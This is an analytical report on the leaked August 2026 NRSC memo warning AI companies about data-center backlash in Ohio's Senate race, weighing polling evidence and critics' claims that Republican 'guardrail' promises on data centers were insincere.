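# Critics' reactions to the leaked Republican memo on data centers, August 2026

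## What the memo said and the Ohio race behind it

On 18 August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the United States Senate, sent artificial intelligence companies a private one-page memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk". The committee warned them that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio could lose his seat because of public hostility to data centers. These are large buildings full of computers, and the ones in dispute mostly train and run AI systems. The news site Axios published the memo on 19 August. Critics variously concluded that Republicans had admitted the industry was unpopular, that their recent promises to restrain it were insincere, that they were misusing public office, or that they wanted money. Husted lost the election in November.

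### The seat and the candidates

Ohio held a Senate election in 2026 because JD Vance had given up his seat to become vice president. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, appointed his lieutenant governor, Husted, to replace Vance until voters could choose someone for the remainder of the term. That election took place on 3 November 2026, the day of the national midterms.

Husted's Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, had far more Senate experience. Brown had served three terms before losing in 2024, when he could not overcome Donald Trump's 11-point victory in Ohio, according to Brookings' *Trump’s approval slump and candidate quality drive 2026 Senate races*.

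In August 2025, Husted led Brown 50% to 44% in an Emerson College poll reported in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Poll Shows Husted Leading Brown by Six, Ramaswamy Over Acton by Ten* (2025). By April 2026, his lead had shrunk to three points in a Bowling Green State University survey, within the margin of error, according to WYSU's *New poll shows races for Ohio governor and U.S. Senate* (2026). In June, Brown led 48% to 45% in a poll from AARP (2026), the organization for older Americans, and 53% to 45% in Fox News' *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026).

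### Why people object to data centers

Ohio has more than 200 data centers, the fifth most of any state, according to ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). Downs's *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (2026), an article for the conservative Daily Signal, reports that developers may add 80 more by 2030. On 17 August, the day before the memo's date, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a $1.5 billion investment in a data center for OpenAI in Pike County.

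Data centers take up a lot of land, draw water for cooling and use enough electricity to strain a local grid. Once built, they employ few people for their size. Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026), in *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*, also cite concerns about noise, air pollution, household wells and the tax breaks that states offer to win the projects. Some of the anger is about AI itself. According to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*, data centers give residents who fear that AI will eliminate jobs a local building to protest against.

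Electricity bills are the complaint that matters most for the Ohio race. Power companies may have to build lines and generating capacity to serve a very large customer such as a data center. If regulators let them recover that spending through general rates, households pay part of it. In the Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Brennan urges data center committee to protect Ohio consumers*, State Representative Brennan, a Democrat from Parma, called for rules that would make data centers pay the full cost of the generation, transmission and distribution their demand requires.

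DeWine defended the projects as valuable to the state's economic development and said people forget that they use data centers every day. Building the centers also creates construction jobs, many for union members, which helps explain why Democrats had been slow to criticize the industry.

By early summer most Ohio voters opposed having an AI data center in their area. In a Fox News poll of 1,015 registered voters in the state, taken between 28 May and 1 June, 65% were opposed and 32% in favor, close to the national pattern. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 41% of voters strongly opposed and only 9% strongly in favor. Democrats and independents made up 54% of the sample, so even if all of them were opposed, at least a fifth of the Republicans must have been too. A Republican candidate with a reputation for bringing data centers to Ohio therefore had a problem with some Republican voters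 as well. Opponents of the industry were meanwhile gathering signatures for a statewide referendum to ban construction outright.

### Husted's record and Brown's advertisements

Husted earned that reputation. As lieutenant governor, he backed tax breaks for the industry and argued that data centers would bring the state great economic benefits, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) refers to his "years of courting the industry".

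Brown spent millions of dollars over the summer publicizing Husted's link to data centers. Three of his television advertisements dealt with the subject, and two were released about 20 July, according to *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters in latest Ohio Senate* (Parks, 2026). In one, the narrator says that Husted "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities" to Ohio and is "a chief reason" the state has so many. Another includes the line "He's been called the face of data centers in Ohio", followed by a question about whom Husted is really working for. Downs notes that the "face" label came from a Cleveland.com report in March. An Ohio ad called data centers "a total scam", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

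WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried about Ohio’s U.S. Senate* judged the ads accurate on their main point, that Husted helped bring a large number of data centers to the state. Whether he was "a chief reason" is harder to check, since the legislature and DeWine's administration also helped shape the tax policy. Brown said in an interview for WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* that Husted "pushed the legislature" to grant $2.5 billion in subsidies.

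By the time of the memo, Husted had changed much of what he said about the industry. In February he said that data centers should produce their own electricity and recycle their water. DeWine paused new tax exemptions for data centers in May. Husted ran no ads on the subject, but after Brown's ads began, he introduced a Senate bill on who pays for the power. ABC News reported that the bill would require states to set standards that keep the costs away from consumers, while WCPO reported that it would encourage states to act. In late July Husted said that Ohio should stop awarding the construction tax break he had once fiercely backed. He said of the companies, "They've earned that backlash." "It's not really a shift," he told Spectrum News in an interview quoted by MPR News (2026), and he said he had always tried to hold the companies accountable.

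About a decade earlier, Brown had celebrated Amazon's data center investments in central Ohio, and both Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund, a political group that backs Senate Republicans, reminded voters of this. But Husted had been more involved, because he had served in the administration that granted the tax breaks and had argued for them himself.

### From the committee to the press

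The memo is dated Tuesday 18 August. Axios describes the recipients as top AI companies, while ABC News describes them as AI companies operating in Ohio. Axios published the main quotations in an exclusive report on Wednesday 19 August and did not name its source. Downs printed longer extracts the same day, along with statements from both campaigns. ABC News obtained its own copy and published that evening, and NPR later reported having one too, so the quotations that circulated do not depend on one outlet's reading of the memo.

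### The argument of the memo

The NRSC opened by calling the race a "dead heat" and then wrote, "The new ingredient (and the new problem) is data centers." The committee said Brown had made them the "centerpiece" of his campaign and his "de facto opponent", and that he was doing so "because it works". It called the subject a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle".

Nearly every report repeated the memo's line that data centers, more than anything else in the contest, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee was ranking them as a bigger drag on its candidate than inflation, Trump's standing in the state or Brown's personal popularity.

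The committee wrote that campaigns and party committees "cannot fix the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy". It said data center companies would have to do that themselves by showing Ohioans "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one", and that the issue would keep dominating the race until they did. Husted had publicly made a similar criticism three weeks earlier, when he said the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining its value.

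The committee ended its argument by appealing to the companies' own interests. It warned that if Husted lost "and data centers get the blame", politicians across the country would notice, and "they will not go near the next one". Officials elsewhere would "treat Ohio as their reason to work against data centers". By that reasoning, a defeat that people blamed on inflation or Trump would not scare anyone away from approving a data center. The committee also wrote that the campaign against data centers would spread well beyond Ohio if the companies did not repair voters' perceptions "quickly". That advice makes sense only if many people had not yet made up their minds.

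In a less quoted passage, the NRSC offered candidates a position to take. It claimed that Americans prefer, "by overwhelming margins", a Republican who would allow data centers only if residents approve them in a local vote and the centers pay for their own power, water and other utilities. The comparison was with a Democrat who wants to halt construction altogether, which the committee added "will cause America to lose the AI race to China".

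The first option was likely to win because the comparison sets a moderate policy against an extreme one and ties the extreme one to a national defeat. The committee gave no percentages or question wording. The comparison also fits the Ohio Senate race badly. Brown's spokesperson told Downs that Ohioans should decide whether companies build data centers in their communities, and Husted's spokeswoman told her that data centers should remain "a local decision". The two campaigns were giving almost the same answer on the issue that the NRSC thought would separate the parties, which left Husted's record as the main difference between them.

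### The polling behind it

ABC News reported that the "dead heat" came from private polling. The NRSC described the result but did not publish the poll, so outsiders could not check its sample, dates or questions. Republicans and AI executives also told Axios, without giving numbers, that internal polls showed data centers were about as popular as spent nuclear waste.

The nearest public evidence is a Fox News poll of 1,008 registered Ohio voters from 6 to 10 August, about a week before the memo. Brown led 53% to 45%. Blanton (2026), in *Economic anxiety and candidate concerns define Ohio Senate race*, reported that 40% of voters called inflation their top issue. Fox News published no figure on data centers from this poll.

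An eight-point lead is hard to reconcile with a tie. Sampling error on the gap between two candidates is roughly six points either way for a sample of that size, and Fox News had found the same 53% to 45% in June. The AARP survey, with Brown three points up, is closer to the tie the committee described. The NRSC may have polled likely voters instead of registered ones, or polled in a better week for the Republican. It also had a reason to call the race close, since companies would see little point in helping a candidate who was well behind.

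Brown released at least two of the three ads between the June and August Fox News polls, and his lead did not change. That is evidence, though not proof, that the ads were not winning over large numbers of new voters. They may have preserved a lead that Republican advertising would otherwise have cut, and sampling error could easily hide a shift of two or three points.

Inflation's place at the top of the list is weaker evidence against the "anchor" claim than it looks, because of how Fox News asks the question. In June its interviewers read out eight issues and had voters pick one. Data centers were not among the eight, and interviewers pressed anyone who gave another answer to choose from the list. The two subjects also overlap in voters' minds. Brown's case against data centers was largely about electricity rates, so a voter angry about a power bill could reasonably have answered "inflation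 and high prices".

The June survey suggests that Husted had a problem separate from his party's. In the same sample, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, had 49%, four points more than Husted. Ramaswamy, unlike Husted, could say that he "had no part" in the state's past data center projects. But Ramaswamy was running against Amy Acton, whom 14% of voters had never heard of, while Husted faced a former three-term senator whom 53% viewed favorably. Husted's own favorable rating was 41%, and 46% of voters were extremely or very concerned that he was too close to Trump. Any of these could explain the four-point gap. The public polls support the NRSC's claim that data centers were unpopular in Ohio, but they cannot confirm that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else.

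## Progressive outlets: the memo as an admission of unpopularity

Two nonprofit news sites on the American left covered the memo on 19 August, the same day as Axios. Common Dreams reported that the NRSC was warning Silicon Valley that its AI businesses were becoming "a massive political liability". In Truthout's *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred*, Zhang (2026) wrote that the committee had "begged AI companies to take action against the public's hatred of data centers". Both sites treated the memo as a private admission by Republicans that the public disliked something the party had promoted.

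### What the two articles quoted

Common Dreams relied on Axios's account of the memo and quoted the committee's warnings that the damage would extend beyond Ohio. The rest of the article covered the national mood, citing a June poll by Echelon Insights and a second Axios report from the same day, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which reported that AI chief executives were in "full panic mode". Industry insiders had privately told Axios that they could not find a message that would change opinion before the midterms.

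Common Dreams also wrote that Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin, had come out against building AI data centers in the state. That overstates his position as The Philadelphia Inquirer described it four days later. Tiffany wanted to repeal tax incentives for data centers but had not called for a moratorium on building them.

The article conveyed that Republicans were frightened but left out the NRSC's belief that it had found a winning position. It also omitted the committee's description of the race as a "dead heat" and its claims that Americans had not made up their minds and preferred conditions on data centers to a ban.

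Zhang linked to a copy of the memo and quoted it at greater length, including the passage about a "toxic brand". The article reports the committee's view that Americans were "still making up their minds" and its advice that candidates talk about making data centers pay for their own utilities. The headline and opening sentence refer to begging and hatred, but not to the committee's view that opinion was still unsettled.

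Truthout's word is "begs", but in the passages that reporters quoted, the committee sounds more like it is scolding the companies. Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026) reports that the committee told them they "have to fix how Ohioans see them" and ended by predicting that a Husted defeat would teach elected officials "a cautionary lesson".

Still, the committee was asking for help, whatever its tone, because it said it could not solve the problem and told someone else to solve it. Brown's campaign manager used the same verb that day in a statement to Downs, accusing Husted of "begging his special-interest buddies and corporate friends" for a bailout. The New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer called the memo "a desperate plea". The word "hatred" exaggerates more, because the committee was writing about perceptions it believed the companies could still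 repair.

### Polls on a data center nearby

When a party admits that an industry it has promoted is unpopular, the admission is usually good evidence, because the party has little reason to invent it. But the NRSC wanted the companies to act, so it had a reason to describe the danger in strong terms. The memo was also about one race in one state, so polls are a better test of whether the country as a whole had turned against data centers.

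Three national surveys asked about a data center close to home: Gallup (2026), Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Common Dreams cited the Echelon result below and attributed it to "Americans", although Echelon had interviewed likely voters.

| Poll | Question | Sample and dates in 2026 | Result |
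|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Favor or oppose building a data center "in your area" to support AI | 1,000 adults by telephone, 2–18 March; margin of error 4 points | 27% in favor, 71% against (48% strongly) |
| Echelon Insights | Whether respondents would want an AI data center in their neighborhood | 1,012 likely voters, 11–14 June; margin of error 3.7 points | 27% in favor, 62% against |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Support or oppose building new data centers in the respondent's area | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online, 16 June–19 July; margin of error 3.5 points | 14% in favor, 61% against (44% strongly), 25% neither |

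Opposition to a local data center rose between early spring and summer, although the table, read in date order, seems to show it falling from 71% in March to 61% in July. The 71% is Gallup's figure and the 61% is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which had found only 49% opposed in February and March. Annenberg's own polls therefore show a rise of 12 percentage points in about four months. The 22-point gap between the two pollsters in early spring likely arose because Annenberg's respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of them did so in the summer. Only 3% of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion. Gallup's 71% probably includes many people who lean against a data center when an interviewer asks them to choose.

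A September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, found 44% in favor of building data centers and 42% against, according to Brookings. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, later quoted a newer Heatmap survey without giving its sample, dates or exact question. In that survey, opponents of data centers outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. In Gallup's March figures, the gaps were 29, 50 and 52 points. Heatmap's gaps could be wider because its survey was later or used a different question.

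All of these pollsters found opposition in both parties. In Gallup's survey, 63% of Republicans opposed a local data center, as did 54% in Annenberg's. Gallup also found more opposition in the Midwest (76%) than nationally. The NRSC's worry about Ohio was therefore consistent with national opinion, and Common Dreams was right to present it that way. It is less certain how many people would base their vote on the issue. Fortune (2026) reported the day after the leak that data centers ranked behind concerns such as the cost of living.

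### The building and the industry

People often object to having something next door that they would accept elsewhere, and Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* interprets the March result as this "not in my backyard" attitude. Polls that ask about the whole country can show how much of the opposition is only to nearby data centers.

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that voters' support for building data centers across the United States fell from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53%. The April survey covered 2,702 registered voters. According to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, a poll by the Economist and YouGov found that 60% of respondents opposed a new data center in their own community, while 48% thought new data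 centers were bad for the country and 22% thought they were good for it. Some of the opposition was local, but Americans had also turned against data center construction in general.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center is the most useful source on whether they had also turned against AI, because it asked the same people about AI and local data centers. While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a statistically insignificant change. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its effect to be negative, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet 64% of the non-users and 60% of the heaviest users opposed a data center in their area. If people opposed data centers mainly as a way of opposing AI, the heaviest users should have been much more tolerant of them.

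Two other findings support this. Change Research found 55% opposition among respondents given a description of data centers that mentioned AI, and 51% among those given one that mentioned only storing and processing information. In April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, and half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth cited the local quality of life, and a similar share cited economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI.

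Some commentators nevertheless see data centers as a stand-in for the industry. The New Republic, in an article that does not mention the memo, called them the "soft underbelly" of Silicon Valley's business model. It argued that most Americans have no say over how companies design their AI models or spend their capital, but can do something about a data center. Brookings argued much the same, noting that data centers need local permits. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg gave both explanations in The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that people's views depended largely on how close they lived to a data center, but that the buildings had also become a symbol of "everybody's issues with AI".

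This argument is compatible with a flat trend in attitudes to AI, because long-standing unease may turn into opposition only when a developer proposes a site nearby. It is harder to reconcile with the views of heavy AI users, who are less uneasy about the technology but oppose data centers almost as often.

Polls about the companies are mixed. In a July survey by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 80% of respondents agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities when they negotiate over data centers. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true figure may be lower, but a majority that large is hard to dismiss.

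Yet Americans like some of the companies that build the most data centers. Blue Rose Research surveyed 4,655 people in December 2025, and 78% viewed Google favorably and 76% Amazon, according to a presentation by the environmental group Climate Power (2026). Only 29% viewed OpenAI favorably, while 36% viewed it unfavorably. For Elon Musk's xAI, the figures were 11% and 33%. Almost four in five had not heard enough about Anthropic to judge it. The survey predates much of the backlash, so these companies may have lost some goodwill since.

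The day after its first article, Common Dreams published *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'*, which quoted a critic who said Republicans were realizing "how wildly unpopular Big AI's agenda is". Critics use "Big AI" for the largest AI and cloud companies. The polls on local data centers do not measure support for that agenda, and the favorability figures suggest that voters do not see the companies as a single group. The closest measure of opinion on the industry's wider aims is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's finding that 68% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, which is a milder position than rejecting those aims.

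### Whether voters had made up their minds

The NRSC itself thought that opinion had not settled. It wrote that Americans were "still making up their minds" and, in a passage that Gizmodo quoted, that Brown's advertisements worked because they brought "new information on a highly relevant, emerging topic". Voters who are still learning about a subject may change their minds. The committee had an obvious motive for calling opinion unsettled, since no company would bother to improve its image with people who had already decided.

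However, groups with other motives reached similar conclusions. *NEW POLL RESULTS* (2026), which the Democratic polling firm Global Strategy Group wrote for Climate Power in June, describes voters' views as "deeply fluid" but also reports serious local objections. In August, Climate Power told Democrats that opinion was "cratering", according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). The group still recommended that they campaign for conditions on data centers, while keeping a moratorium as an option.

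Poll results on data centers depend heavily on the answers offered. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted by Morning Consult from 17 to 19 July, gave 2,202 registered voters three positions. Only 14% said communities should support data centers, and 29% said communities should limit them because the costs outweigh the benefits. The largest group, 42%, said data centers bring benefits but need stronger rules to protect residents, and 15% were unsure. ARI favors regulation, and its middle option was easy to like. But in Annenberg's survey, conducted in the same weeks, 61% opposed a local data center, and many of those opponents would apparently accept one on the right terms.

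In a social media post that Common Dreams quoted, the pollster Adam Carlson argued that "charm offensives" would have worked better before the local backlash, which was "very predictable". The companies "got greedy", Carlson wrote, and were now trying to catch up when it was "probably too late". The argument is plausible because advertising is more likely to persuade people who have no firm opinion than people who have heard the case against and have reason to distrust the sponsor.

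The speed of the change supports Carlson. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) estimated in June that public support for a local data center had fallen from a little under half to about 20% in six months. Nearly half of Gallup's respondents were already strongly opposed in March, and the NRSC sent its memo only eleven weeks before the election.

However, *Data Centers* (2026), by the Rainey Center, a think tank, found that support rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern data centers recycle water. An effect that large would be unlikely to last through a real campaign, because respondents in such a test hear one favorable fact and answer immediately, whereas voters in Ohio were also seeing Brown's advertisements. The NRSC put those advertisements at more than 6,000 rating points, so the average viewer would have seen one about 60 times.

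Carlson complained about the timing. Tech Policy Press had made a related criticism in March, when the White House released the ratepayer protection pledge, a voluntary promise by companies to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. It also thought the effort came too late, but it mainly objected that the companies were nowhere near covering their costs and that the pledge disguised this.

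The polls fit that explanation better than one based on timing alone. In a later Echelon Insights survey, reported in RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, 57% viewed data centers unfavorably and 52% wanted local governments to ban them. Opposition eased when the question assumed that the companies would pay for any increase in bills, so voters seem to care about who pays. In the Rainey Center poll, 61% wanted Congress to make the companies' pledge legally binding, and only 15% thought the voluntary version was enough.

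## The charge that Republicans were deceiving voters

By August 2026, a growing number of Republican candidates were promising "guardrails", conditions on data centers short of a halt to construction. They wanted companies to pay for their own power, communities to have a say and states to withdraw tax breaks. Polls suggested that voters liked these ideas, and some critics thought Republicans would drop them after the election.

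### Who made the accusation

In a statement on Wednesday 19 August, Charlie Blaettler accused Republicans and "AI's unaccountable billionaires" of looking for a new way to "pull the wool over the eyes of the public" so that they could get "a Congress that will do their bidding". Blaettler is political director of the Guardrails Alliance, a coalition that works to expose the AI industry's political influence. Blaettler also said that Republicans were realizing how unpopular "Big AI's agenda" was and were "panicking because they sold out to the AI industry". Common Dreams quoted the "pull the wool" phrase the next day in a headline that named only the Republicans.

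The Common Dreams article is mainly about Republican candidates who had changed position. Weigel (2026) had described the change in *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers*, published by the news site Semafor on the afternoon of 19 August, and Common Dreams took most of its examples from that report. Common Dreams mentioned the NRSC's memo in only one sentence, which quoted the "sleeper issue" line. Weigel mentioned the memo only in a list of links at the end, and the quoted parts of Blaettler's statement don't refer to it. Common Dreams also misdated one of its main examples, placing Texas Governor Greg Abbott's audit of data centers in June. Abbott had called for new laws in June but ordered the audit in August.

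The memo is still relevant to the accusation because the NRSC was writing privately to the companies that Republicans were supposedly protecting. If the talk of guardrails was a pretense, the NRSC might well have told the companies so in a private message. The passages that reporters published contain no such reassurance. The committee's stated position, local votes and self-funded utilities, roughly matched what candidates were telling the public.

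But the committee recommended that position because it was popular. The Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* summarized the passage as advice on where Republicans stood on "stronger political ground". The committee also wanted politicians to keep approving data centers after the election, so Blaettler was right that the party and the industry shared an aim. However, candidates who campaigned for guardrails instead of a moratorium were fairly open about wanting construction to continue.

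### Telling a tactical change from a sincere one

A candidate who changes position because of a poll has not necessarily deceived anyone. If the candidate wins and keeps the promise, voters get what they asked for, whatever the motive. Deceit requires making a promise without expecting to keep it, and outsiders have to infer that from the candidate's conduct.

The timing of a politician's change in position is weak evidence of sincerity, since both sincere converts and opportunists tend to change when the public does. The kind of measure the politician chooses is better evidence, because a law is hard to undo and passing one may anger allies, while a governor can withdraw a directive with a letter. The best evidence is what politicians do after an election, when they still hold power but no longer need the votes.

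Abbott's Democratic opponent, state representative Gina Hinojosa, proposed both of these stronger tests in August. She told Weigel that everyone knew Abbott would "change his position the day after the election". If he were serious, she said, he would call a special session of the legislature to repeal the tax breaks and protect Texans by law.

### Abbott's pause in Texas

In 2015 Abbott signed a law exempting large data center projects from sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). In November 2025 he appeared with Google executives as they announced a $40 billion investment, and he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

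Texas Governor Abbott changed course on data centers on 10 June 2026, ten weeks before the memo, so the NRSC's warning cannot have prompted the change. Sentendrey and Ardary (2026), in *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*, reported that he wanted the legislature to pass sweeping regulations in its 2027 session. Any vote would therefore come after the election. On 30 June, at a campaign stop in Bullard, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and said of the companies, "We must eliminate the tax break they are getting."

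In August he moved from proposals to orders, telling the state's electricity regulators and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data center seeking a connection, and pausing approvals in the meantime. He publicized this directive again after the memo leaked, according to Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026). On 21 September he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing air pollution and stormwater permits to data center projects until the state had finished its reviews.

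The pause did not work well at first. In October the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that the commission's automated filing system was still clearing some construction permits. The commission then suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper. Officials were evidently willing to enforce the order once someone pointed out the gap, but they acted two weeks before the election, when a governor with either motive would have wanted it fixed.

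Hinojosa's campaign website called the pause on permits "a scam" and predicted that Abbott would "likely lift it on November 4th, right after the election". Abbott lost to Hinojosa on 3 November. On 13 November, nine days after the predicted date, his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect nearby communities. The commission was issuing permits again by 16 November.

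The official reason does not match the condition Abbott had set. In a September letter, he told the commission to wait until ERCOT, the grid operator, "completes its review", according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune report. By 5 November ERCOT had collected answers from 433 of 465 projects, which it considered enough for a statistically meaningful analysis. But it did not plan to report its findings until 10 December, and regulators were to discuss them a week later. Abbott had also told the commission to wait for the Texas Water Development Board, but the November explanation concerned only ERCOT. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen complained that the commission was issuing permits without sharing ERCOT's results or explaining how it would use them.

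One of the first approvals was an air permit for a 35-turbine gas-fired power plant that will serve a $24 billion data center project planned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The approval was odd because the governor had spent the summer warning about the effects of data centers on their neighbors, and the study of those effects came out only a month later.

Abbott's decision to end the pause is the strongest evidence for Blaettler's charge in any candidate's conduct. It is not conclusive. Hinojosa had predicted how Abbott would act once the election was over, but his defeat gave him a reason to hurry, and he might have waited for the December report if he had won. Hinojosa had promised a moratorium on "any new permits" and takes office on 19 January, so developers had about two months left to get permits from a friendlier administration. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen called the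 approvals "Abbott's lame-duck-permitting push". The pause was also designed to be temporary, so ending it did not in itself break a promise. Ending it before the review was complete is harder to defend, and Abbott's office did not immediately respond when the Texas Tribune asked for comment.

Abbott's promise to repeal the tax break will remain untested, because the legislature convenes on 12 January and he will be governor for only one week of the session. Other Republicans have continued to support repeal since the election. Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, is one of 23 senators backing a repeal bill, so Abbott's conduct is weak evidence of what the rest of his party in Texas intended.

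Hinojosa's argument about laws holds regardless of Abbott's motives, because he imposed the pause without the legislature and could end it the same way. She will have the same power over her own directives. She too has changed her tone since winning. During the campaign, she burned a copy of the tax break law in a video. Afterward, she told CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers", and said on Fox News that she looked forward to working with Musk if Texans benefited. She has not withdrawn her call for a moratorium.

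### Four candidates who lost

Vivek Ramaswamy, Tom Tiffany, Mike Rogers and Tom Barrett all lost on 3 November. None of them will hold the office he ran for, so whether they meant their promises has to be judged by what they said and did before the election.

Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, said in 2025 that he wanted a friendlier regulatory environment for anyone building "an AI data center or Bitcoin mining firm or whatever". According to Weigel, he changed his position after the May primary. On 6 August he announced three "nonnegotiable" requirements, including free electricity for families living near a data center, according to The Vindicator's *Ramaswamy, Acton take positions on data centers* (2026). He also promised an executive order halting new construction unless communities received tax breaks and environmental protections.

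Candidates often move toward the center after a primary, which makes the timing look tactical, but by then the new position was hardly distinctive. *All candidates for Ohio governor have this in common* (Trau, 2026) reported on 7 August that every candidate, including Ramaswamy's opponent, Acton, was proposing some form of moratorium unless developers met certain conditions. Acton was leading by 50.7% to 46% with 81% of the votes counted when *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad* (Skinner, 2026) reported her victory.

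Tiffany, a congressman running for governor of Wisconsin, had called data centers "exciting new technology" only a few months before August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By August, he opposed their tax incentives and wanted communities to have a say and the centers to pay for their electricity. Common Dreams considered this a pose, given his House voting record and fundraising.

Tiffany is more open to criticism for how he described his opponent. He had expected to face Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who supported a moratorium, but Democrats chose David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, who did not support one. Tiffany's campaign called him "Data Center David" and circulated a 2025 clip in which Crowley favored making Wisconsin an "AI and data hub". Many progressives who had backed Hong shared the posts. Weigel pointed out that Crowley, like Tiffany, wanted community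 input and wanted data centers to pay for their power, so the attack hid how little the two men disagreed. A voter who chose Tiffany because the nickname made him seem the tougher candidate would have been misled, even if Tiffany was sincere about his own policy. However, the clip was genuine, and Crowley had become less enthusiastic about data centers, much as Tiffany had. Tiffany conceded on election night, according to MPR News' *Democrat David Crowley declares victory in Wisconsin governor's race over Trump ally* (2026).

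Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, went further than either of them, calling for a one-year statewide moratorium in the week of the memo. Newsweek counted this among the Republican responses to the NRSC's warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer cited it as an example of new Republican skepticism but did not report any earlier position of his.

If Rogers was following the committee's advice, he followed it loosely. The memo had presented a halt to construction as the Democrats' position, yet Rogers, one of the NRSC's own Senate candidates, proposed a one-year halt. But the promise would have committed him to little, because a United States senator has no vote in a state legislature, where a statewide moratorium would normally have to pass. NOTUS's *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution* observed that Republicans in tough races were embracing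 restrictions while most elected Republicans still promoted construction. That pattern suggests that electoral danger explains more of the change than a general rethinking in the party. Rogers lost to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, according to the Associated Press' *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race* (2026).

Barrett, a first-time target of data center advertising in a closely fought Michigan House seat, did not admit to changing his position. In an ad that began on 19 August, the day the memo became public, he said he had "stood up to my own party" by voting against giving tax dollars to data centers. If he cast that vote as he described it, he opposed subsidies before his opponent made them an election issue, so his position was not a sudden reversal. He had probably prepared the ad before the memo became public, since ads take time to make. He also attacked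 "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to preserve local control over data centers, Newsweek reported.

Barrett's opponent, the progressive activist William Lawrence, called the ad "outrageous" and said voters would not accept half measures. Lawrence supported a moratorium, while Barrett had campaigned the day before the ad with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned that a broad moratorium was "kind of a dangerous prospect right now". The complaint about half measures is a disagreement over policy, and a candidate can sincerely favor a half measure. Roth (2026) reported in *Barrett, Lawrence target data centers to bridge divides* that both men were still campaigning on the subject a week before the vote. Lawrence won, according to CBS News' *Progressive William Lawrence beats GOP Rep. Tom Barrett in key Michigan district* (2026).

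Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to Climate Power, told Axios that if Republicans kept both houses of Congress, their members would be an "army for data centers" on behalf of President Trump, who strongly supported the industry. By this argument, even a Republican who sincerely believed in guardrails could vote against them under pressure from the White House. The argument is more persuasive for candidates for Congress, such as Rogers and Barrett, than for candidates for governor, because governors can act on permits and taxes without Trump's agreement, as Abbott did.

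### Answering voters

Asked about Abbott's shift in August, his spokesperson Catherine Frazier told The New York Times, "Data center growth cannot come at the expense of Texans' livelihoods." Her statement defends the new policy but doesn't explain what happened to the old one. A fuller defense is that elected officials should respond when their constituents object, and that objections among Republicans had been growing for months.

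There is good evidence for that. In February, *Costs, local backlashes cause GOP state legislators to cool* (Larreal, 2026) reported that Republican legislators in several states wanted to pause construction, breaking with Trump and most of the party in Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a Republican precinct meeting in Falls County, Texas, in late March, where party member Rena Schroeder proposed that the party call for a ban. The others shouted her down and told her to ask for regulations instead, and she quit the party on the spot. By July, conservative activists were pushing Republican officials toward guardrails, according to *The right rises against data centers* (Plautz, 2026). The activists included Amy Kremer, a Georgia organizer who had come up through the Tea Party movement.

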